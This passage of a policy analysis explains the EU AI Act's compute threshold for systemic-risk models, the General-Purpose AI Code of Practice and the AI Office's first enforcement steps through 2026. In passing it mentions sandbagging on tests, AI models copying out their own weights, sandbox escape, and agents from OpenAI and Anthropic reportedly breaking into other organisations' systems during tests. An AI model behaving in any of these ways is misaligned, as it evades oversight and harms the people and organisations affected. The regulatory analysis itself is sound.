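The rule for synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model wrote five trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to just over 10^25. If the developer published the synthetic data, that part would no longer count and the model would drop below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data, but that reason hardly applies to a developer that generated the data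 itself.

Because of the 30% margin of error, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25. The developer must document its method and assumptions so the Commission can check whether the estimate was reasonable.

### Why 10^25, and how many models exceed it

The negotiators' draft of late November 2023 set the threshold at 10^26, the level at which President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a month earlier, required developers to report to the US government. By 6 December they had lowered it to 10^25. The recitals describe compute as a relevant measure of capabilities but do not explain the choice of 10^25, and the negotiators' reasons are hard to establish because trilogues leave few public records.

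The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP made a large practical difference, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about twice the lower threshold. It was probably the first model above 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed it, and the Act, which ChatGPT had done much to shape, would have presumed systemic risk for none of the models then on sale.

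In its December 2024 FAQ, the European Commission still described the developers of models above the threshold as "a handful of companies" and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. The number in 2026 is almost certainly higher, but outside counts have become less reliable because many leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or training runs. Providers must notify the Commission of these models, which should give it a more reliable count than anyone else has.

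More than 30 models now exceed the threshold, so it no longer singles out only "the most advanced models", as it was meant to. The Commission can deal with this without changing the number, by accepting rebuttals from providers whose models trail the frontier. But each provider must then argue its own case and meet the duties in the meantime, which is more work for everyone than raising the threshold once. France argued after the December deal that 10^25 was too low. The growth in the number of models above the threshold supports that view if the aim is to single out the frontier, but less so if models at GPT-4's level are dangerous enough to need the extra duties, whatever newer models can do.

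### The case for a compute filter

Compute is useful as a threshold mainly because developers know it early. A company has to reserve chips long before training starts. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the guidelines assume for Nvidia's H100 chip, 16,000 of these chips would take about 56 days to train the larger model in the table above, and would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 15 days. Anyone planning such a run would know that it would cross the threshold. A test of the finished model would come too late if risk assessment is meant to be under way during development.

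Training compute is also fairly easy to check, because the Commission can compare the figure a developer reports with the developer's records of chips and running time. Benchmark scores are harder to verify, since they depend on which tests a developer picks and how well it prompts the model. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra duties could also train a model to do badly on a test. To understate compute, it would have to falsify records that its cloud provider may also hold.

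Because compute is expensive, the threshold mostly spares universities and small firms even without a separate exemption. Hacker and colleagues accept that a law may use a bright line to avoid burdening small companies or to focus enforcement, but they object that the Act makes the line part of its definition of systemic risk. They would define systemic risk broadly and then state openly that Article 55 covers only some of the models that pose it. On its own, this change would not affect which models have to comply.

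The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. A first filter doesn't have to be precise if someone corrects its mistakes. Providers can rebut the presumption for models that are less capable than their compute suggests, and the Commission can use the Annex XIII criteria to designate models that are more capable. Most of the harder cases are of the second kind, because providers have much more reason to show that a model is weaker than presumed than to disclose that it is stronger.

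### What the filter misses, and what the Commission can repair

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 7 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. The 2026 model would not have high-impact capabilities under the Act, because Article 3(64) defines these relative to the most advanced models. But if the 2023 model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so could the 2026 one. The Commission could lower the threshold by delegated act, but this would also catch many harmless models. It cannot change the definition in Article 3(64), because that requires the full legislative procedure.

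Distillation creates a different gap, because a small model trained on a large model's answers can pick up much of the large model's ability, but the compute used to train the large model does not count toward the small model's total. A developer could exploit this by training one very large model for internal use and selling only smaller models distilled from it. The compute used to generate private training data does count, as in the example above, but it is often small compared with the compute used to train the large model. The Commission could still designate the small model if it matched the most capable models, since benchmark results are among the criteria in Annex XIII.

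Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, but under the guidelines only compute currently triggers that duty, either for a new model or for a large enough modification of an existing one. A model that matched the frontier with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would strictly speaking be in the systemic-risk tier from the start, with all the duties that apply there. Its developer would not have to notify the Commission, however, so the Commission would have to learn of the model some other way. The Commission could close this gap with a delegated act that made a benchmark score a second trigger for notification. It has not done so, and it would need to replace any benchmark frequently as models improved.

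Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers, has become a major part of training since the Act was drafted. Its compute counts toward the threshold because it updates the model's parameters, but the 6 × parameters × tokens formula leaves it out unless the developer adds it separately. Reinforcement learning may also improve some abilities, such as mathematics and programming, far more per operation than further pre-training would. If so, total compute is a weaker indicator of what a model can do than it was in 2023, even when calculated correctly.

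This may explain why newer models sometimes use less compute than older ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was generally the better model. Both probably used well over 10^25 operations, so the threshold would have caught both. The example is a bigger problem for how the Commission handles rebuttals, because it treats how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold as evidence of whether the model is among the most advanced. Compute is less reliable for ranking models near the top than for separating frontier models from the rest.

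Compute spent while people use a model does not count toward the threshold. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and they generally do better on hard tasks when they spend more time on them. A developer can therefore raise a model's performance after release without further training. Other companies can do so too, by giving the model tools or building software around it that splits a task into steps. The European Commission calls this "scaffolding" and names it as a reason why a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk because Annex XIII takes account of tools, autonomy and scalability. However, it will usually have to rely on tests done after release, so it loses the early warning that makes compute attractive as a measure.

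Hacker and colleagues add that compute gives no information about how widely people use a model or what they use it for. A modest model built into power grids or welfare offices may do more damage than a very large one with few customers. Annex XIII includes reach among its criteria, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities, so the Commission seems to have the power to designate widely used models. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider could argue that a popular model without those capabilities cannot pose it. The Commission's FAQ takes the broader view that models with an equivalent impact can also pose systemic risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the Act supports that view.

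All these fixes take time. After drafting a delegated act, the Commission must wait three to six months for possible objections. It designates models one at a time, and a developer may release a better model before the Commission has gathered evidence on the previous one. The scientific panel could speed up designation by alerting the Commission, if the panel meets often enough and has access to information that developers do not publish.

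None of these powers reaches a dangerous specialised model such as ESM3 unless the Commission first decides that the model is general-purpose.

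## The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act leaves it to codes of practice under Article 56 to specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much, and how many days a provider has to report an incident.

The Act relies on a code partly because harmonised standards, which supply the technical detail for EU product laws, take years to write, and in 2023 there was no agreed method for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts could draft a code in months and revise it as testing improved. A code also suited the governments that had asked for codes of conduct instead of binding duties during the 2023 negotiations.

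The AI Office organises the drafting of a code, which should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to DATUREX's *Art. 56 AI Act*. The Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, then publish an assessment of whether it does. According to *Article 56*, on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission may also approve a code by implementing act, which gives it "general validity" across the EU. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code and let the Commission write common rules if there was no adequate code by 2 August. This gave even companies that disliked the idea of a code a reason to help draft one.

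The Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose AI models began. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate, but it mentions no implementing act.

### What a signature is worth

A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*. Hacker and colleagues and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) both overstate this protection by calling it a "presumption of conformity", a term from product law. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could accept that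 a provider had followed every measure and still find a breach of Article 55.

The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission says it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that their openness will earn them "increased trust". The Act also requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A provider can sign only some chapters, but it loses these benefits for the rest. It can withdraw its signature at any time.

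A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis, so in practice the Code is a benchmark for non-signatories too. The provider may also get more requests for information and access to its models, because the Office will know less about how the provider works.

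### Drafting the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts in autumn 2024 to lead the drafting. They worked in four groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the subjects of the systemic-risk groups as risk assessment, technical measures to reduce risk, and governance. Their chairs were the Vienna-based AI researcher Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, and the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

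The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each from companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Model providers also had their own workshops. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that they had spent their time refining individual commitments instead of making the parts fit together.

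The most contested change concerned the risks that every provider must assess. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable disagreement over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme dangers, such as weapons and loss of control, or give equal weight to fundamental rights. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the main risks, while the third moved it to a second list for providers to consider. In March 2025, members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including the former rapporteur Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission that this rewrote the law. The final text kept discrimination off the main list but requires providers to draw on the second list when they look for further risks.

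The drafters also had to decide whether outsiders should test models. The Act's recitals mention "internal or independent external testing" but do not require external testing, and in December 2023 negotiators had dropped a plan to make outside red-teaming compulsory. The third draft nevertheless called for outside assessment before release. Google and Meta had already complained publicly that the drafts went beyond the Act, and Google's objections included outside testing. The final Code keeps the requirement, but a provider can skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

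The second draft also attached key performance indicators to its measures, which would have given the AI Office something concrete to count. The final Code has no such indicators, which gives providers more flexibility but requires the Office to judge more often whether a measure is "appropriate", a word used throughout the text.

### The Safety and Security chapter

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard documentation form, and the copyright chapter sets out commitments on matters such as web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. Both help any provider meet Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition, reproduces that chapter's ten commitments and a statement by the chairs.

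#### The framework

A provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide plan for managing systemic risk. The plan must set out:

- when the provider will test a model during development;
- how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards each level of risk calls for;
- when it expects its models to reach the next level of risk;
- who in the company is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions.

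METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template with example wording for each part. After releasing a model, a provider must review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if something suggests it is inadequate, such as a serious incident with a similar model elsewhere.

#### Four risks to assess

The provider must then identify the systemic risks that come from its model. Four are compulsory:

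- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

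The provider also has to look for other risks beyond the four compulsory ones, starting from examples that include major accidents, threats to privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. Each risk must be specific to the most advanced models, so many harms to fundamental rights may be excluded because older models cause them too. The Commission seems to take a broader view. When its enforcement powers began, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

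#### Analysis

For each risk, the provider gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number if the method is state of the art.

The rules on testing are more demanding. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using tools and extra training if necessary, and must at least match what a real attacker could do. If a criminal group could remove the model's refusals, a test in which the model refuses to help proves little. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs worse because it detects a test. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

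The outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

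Much of this no longer applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and creates no materially different danger. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, but only if the provider knows its characteristics well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption spares providers from repeating tests on minor variants, but the reference model may never have been tested to the Code's standard.

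#### Deciding what is acceptable

The provider sets the level of acceptable risk. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Californian developer might put a model in its second cyber tier if it can break into a small company's network unaided, and in the third if it can break into a power grid's. The provider must justify its tiers and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. The Code does not prescribe any tier or a maximum probability of harm.

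The provider may continue to develop, release or use the model only if, under the criteria it has set, it finds each risk acceptable and all the risks together acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model.

Some companies' frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company accept a danger because rivals' comparable models already pose it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict evidence and procedures. Without that limit, each company could justify its own release by pointing to the least careful developer.

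#### Safeguards

Safety measures have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The Code's examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask and releasing the model in stages.

The provider must protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, it must be ready for an attack by about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million, and for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves. This minimum does not include attacks by governments, but the provider must also prepare for any other attackers it expects. These requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

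The Code also requires the company to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of its organisation. It presumes that the company has done so if it follows a model arrangement in which, for example, the senior manager who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and offers a detailed checklist, which suggests that the original wording left providers unsure what to do.

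#### The model report

Before release, the provider describes all this in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer be true. It includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any outside evaluators' reports, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

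The public sees much less, because a provider publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details.

#### Incident reports

The Code sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires from providers. The deadlines run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, and also apply if the provider has good reason to suspect this.

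| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

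Providers have more time to report a death than a breach, presumably because a stolen model or a failing power grid can go on causing harm. They update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days.

### One model from training to release

Suppose the Californian developer signs the Code and plans its first model above 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027, starts training a week later and releases the model on 1 September.

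| Date | Stage | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The developer knows that the training run will pass the threshold | The notification under Article 52 |
| By 1 March | Training is under way | The Framework, in full, within five business days of its approval inside the company |
| March to June | The developer runs quick tests at the points set in its Framework | Nothing, unless the Office asks |
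| July and August | Full risk assessment, with outside evaluators | Nothing, unless the Office asks |
| 1 September | Release | The Model Report |
| By 1 March 2028 | The model is still among the developer's most capable | An updated Model Report |
| By 1 September 2028 | Yearly review of the Framework | The new version, if the Framework changes |

The developer must also have its Article 53 documents ready at release, including the public summary of training data. If it later changes the model in a way that undermines its safety case, such as by giving the model new tools, it must update the Model Report before the change goes live.

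The AI Office can therefore read the developer's general plan about six months before launch but may not see the case for this model until launch day. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, here by 22 September, and provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead in the meantime. The Code has no waiting period for the Office to study a report or object, which fits a law that relies on checks after a product reaches the market. This may be good enough for a chatbot that can be withdrawn, but no authority can recall the copies of a model whose weights have been published.

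### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha also signed, although both had argued in 2023 for regulating applications rather than models. No Chinese developer is on the list. Several of the smaller signatories probably have no model near the threshold for systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters for only some of the 21. The chairs wrote that chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have to meet Article 55.

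The Commission also released a list of more than 180 signatories to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content in August 2026, as Help Net Security reports.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In July 2025 it announced that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and called the copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, which apply to it regardless.

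Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still absent from the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI, which signed one chapter, has not signed the other two.

Despite its refusal, Meta has a safety framework, dated 14 July 2025, a few days before Kaplan's statement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares it and four other developers' frameworks with the Code's measures. Meta could use its framework as evidence under Article 55, but would have to explain any gaps between the framework and the Code.

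### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan's complaint has some support in the text. The Code has requirements on outside evaluators, the division of responsibilities inside a company and a "healthy risk culture", none of which Article 55 mentions. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's detailed rules on compliance and audit structures may conflict with the way companies already work. The firm also finds that the Code leaves some things open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

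The Code is voluntary, but the AI Office expects companies that don't sign to compare themselves with it. A stronger justification for the Code is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Article 56 asks for codes that set out how. A company can hardly assess or reduce these risks without deciding who is responsible and checking its own tests. The Code also accepts other methods that work as well or better, and it lets providers adapt the division of responsibilities to their size and structure.

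Leading companies had also adopted some of these practices before anyone required them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with the companies' existing voluntary commitments. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) still expected the final version to push them towards safer practice. A company can drop a voluntary policy without explaining itself to anyone, which is not true of a commitment that a regulator checks.

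Meta and Google have their strongest case on outside evaluation, because legislators considered making it compulsory and decided against it. A non-signatory could cite the recital to argue that its internal tests are enough. The AI Office would have to assess that argument under the Act and could not simply point to the Code.

### Do companies set their own limits?

The opposite objection is that the Code lets providers decide how much risk the public should bear. Providers must set their criteria before deciding on a release, which partly answers this objection because it makes it harder for a company to loosen the criteria when a promising model fails them. But a company can still set lenient criteria at the start, or revise its Framework between models, as long as it records the change and the reasons.

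*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes the related criticism that the Code requires risk tiers and thresholds without enough guidance on turning them into a working system. Two developers with equally dangerous models could set different tiers, each justify their choice, and reach opposite decisions about release.

The drafters would have struggled to set a common limit in 2025. Nobody could reliably measure how much a given model raises the chance of a biological attack, so a legal maximum such as one in a million would have been hard to enforce. Developers also know their own models best. These are good reasons to let companies propose the limits, but they don't justify keeping a company's limit if the regulator thinks it too high.

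Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a provider's tiers were too lax to meet the duty to reduce systemic risks under Article 55. This protects the public, but the Commission would need people who can challenge a company's technical case, and the chairs thought it had too few. They called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, better recruitment of technical experts, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

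The chairs also wanted regular updates, with emergency changes possible in rare cases. The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years. But signatories have to sign each new version, so if the AI Office tightened the limits, a company could decline to sign and use alternative means of compliance.

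## The AI Office's powers and their first use

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers, test their models, order changes and impose fines.

The AI Office treats "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as a "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Dialogues suit questions that neither side can answer yet, such as how to test for a new danger, and engineers may speak more freely when a wrong answer cannot lead to a fine. But the public learns little about what a provider has promised, and the promises are not binding.

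### Requests, evaluations and orders

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Californian developer reported that its new model gave little help to someone making a biological weapon, the Office could ask for the test results behind that claim.

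The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

For these evaluations, the Act mentions access to a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses, and through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the powers began, is more specific and lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs.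 The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, so it could not offer only a slow connection or a version that refuses every dangerous question.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the testers' work. Otherwise, the provider could learn which questions the Commission asks and train the next version to answer them well.

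The Commission can have independent experts do the testing, either by appointing members of the scientific panel directly or by choosing others through an open call. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert they consider unsuitable. These checks are sensible, but the one on contracts may count against the most experienced candidates, because people who have tested the most advanced models have often done so under agreements with the developers.

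Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92, and not just a review of documents, has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

The Commission can hold another structured dialogue before it requires any of this. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour. He thinks providers will learn from the first dialogues how much the Office will accept, and that vague assurances would be a bad sign. Under the implementing regulation,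 the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The full sequence could take many months, but the implementing regulation allows a faster route in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act.

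Since the Code of Practice has no waiting period before release, interim measures are the Commission's quickest formal way to stop a launch. However, the Act's articles on model providers don't mention them, and the Commission based the implementing regulation on two provisions, one on evaluations and one on the procedure for fines. A provider could therefore argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that urgent cases need a quicker way to do so.

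### Fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the model rules, ignoring an information request, answering one misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation or disobeying an order.

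Published accounts disagree about the maximum fine for refusing information or access. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million. Mondaq's figures match the single ceiling in Article 101, so Christoph's appear to be a mistake. The lower figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading information that companies give to notified bodies or national authorities.

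Other reports mention fines of up to 7% of turnover. For example, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gave a range for the whole Act that went up to €35 million or 7%. That maximum applies to the practices banned by Article 5, which concern AI systems. A developer would face it for selling a banned system, but not for failing to assess its model's risks.

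Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then see the evidence against it, though only named outside lawyers and experts may see the most sensitive documents. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine for model providers is lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act and the 4% in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. However, the Commission fines model providers itself, while national regulators enforce the GDPR. Christoph notes that critics have accused some of these regulators of being inconsistent and having too few resources.

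### The scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the AI Office on matters such as how to test models and which ones to classify as having systemic risk. It must include at least one expert from each EU country and no more than three from any country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The European Commission reports that most members work at universities and that the panel has nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired two of the groups that drafted the Code of Practice, are also members. They know the Code well, but they may have to advise on enforcing a text they helped write.

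The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert". Article 90 lets the panel send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to, and must inform the AI Board first. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on the panel's behalf.

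Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission expected the scientific panel's alerts to help it monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten months of that year.

The regulation that set up the panel, published on EUR-Lex, also lets national authorities ask for its help through the AI Office. An authority in a small country may have nobody who can examine a system built on a large language model, so this help could matter as much to some governments as the panel's work on frontier models.

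### Who supervises what

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems built on their provider's own model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Omnibus also gave the Office sole charge of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems.

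| Model or system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The Californian developer's general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that the developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| The Lyon firm's CV screener, built on the developer's model | National authorities |
| An AI assistant inside a very large platform, whoever made the model | AI Office |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

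There are exceptions for sectors with their own regulators, where the European Parliament says that national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases.

The Omnibus change lets one authority examine a developer's chatbot and the model inside it together. When something goes wrong, it is often unclear which of the two caused it, and a national authority supervising only the chatbot might struggle to get information about the model. The disadvantage is that two almost identical recruitment tools built on the same model can have different supervisors, who might reach different conclusions.

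The Office's powers also differ between systems and models. For the systems that it alone supervises, it can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. It has no such power over models under Articles 91 to 93. If it suspected the Californian developer of hiding bad test results, it could request the records and test the model, but it could inspect the laboratory only if it was investigating one of the developer's systems.

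Outsiders have three ways to bring a problem to the Office, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes:

- Anyone can use the complaints tool, but it covers only AI systems, and people must identify themselves.
- People who work with a provider, such as engineers and contractors, can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are.
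- Companies that build on another firm's model can complain under Article 89 that its provider has broken the model rules.

The Lyon firm could therefore complain that the Californian developer had not published a proper summary of its training data, and it would have a right to comment before the Commission closed any proceedings its complaint had started. A novelist who suspected that the developer had trained on her books could not use the complaints tool. She could write to the Office, but Article 89 would not require the Office to treat her letter as a complaint.

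### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers about three weeks after they began, almost certainly on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, online by 26 August, had already reported that the Commission had used the powers "this week".

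The requests covered safety and security, including how providers protect their models, whether independent experts evaluate them and how providers monitor their use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests also covered how providers comply with EU copyright law and asked for the summaries of training data that they should already have published.

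Sources also disagree about who received which questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests as a whole went to more than 30 providers. Mondaq applies that number only to the copyright questions, which it says went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal dialogues. Mondaq's version is more plausible because few companies have models with systemic risk, so a request about external evaluations would make little sense for 30 of them. It also fits a Commission spokesman's remark, cited by Cornelißen, that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. According to Virkkunen, the safety questions went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

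In Mätzler's slightly different account, systemic-risk providers received additional questions about Article 55. There may have been two versions of the same letter or two separate requests, but either way the safety questions went to a smaller group.

The requests appear to be legally binding, and ignoring one would be a considerable risk, even though the Office titled them "Simple request for information". In the rules for AI systems that the Office supervises, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. Requests to model providers under Article 91 are different. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, with fines of up to 3% of turnover for ignoring them. Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that such requests would become mandatory in August.

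Christoph had suggested in May that the Office send requests to every signatory of the Code, asking how they were meeting their commitments. That would have given it a record of each company's practices before any dispute arose. The Office concentrated its copyright requests on companies that had not been talking to it. This makes sense given its limited staff, and it gives other companies a reason to join the dialogues. However, companies that talk to the Office may still have weak safeguards, and the public learns less about them.

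### What followed, up to December 2026

The requests came a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

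On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was restating the law, though, and the Commission did not announce that it was considering a recall.

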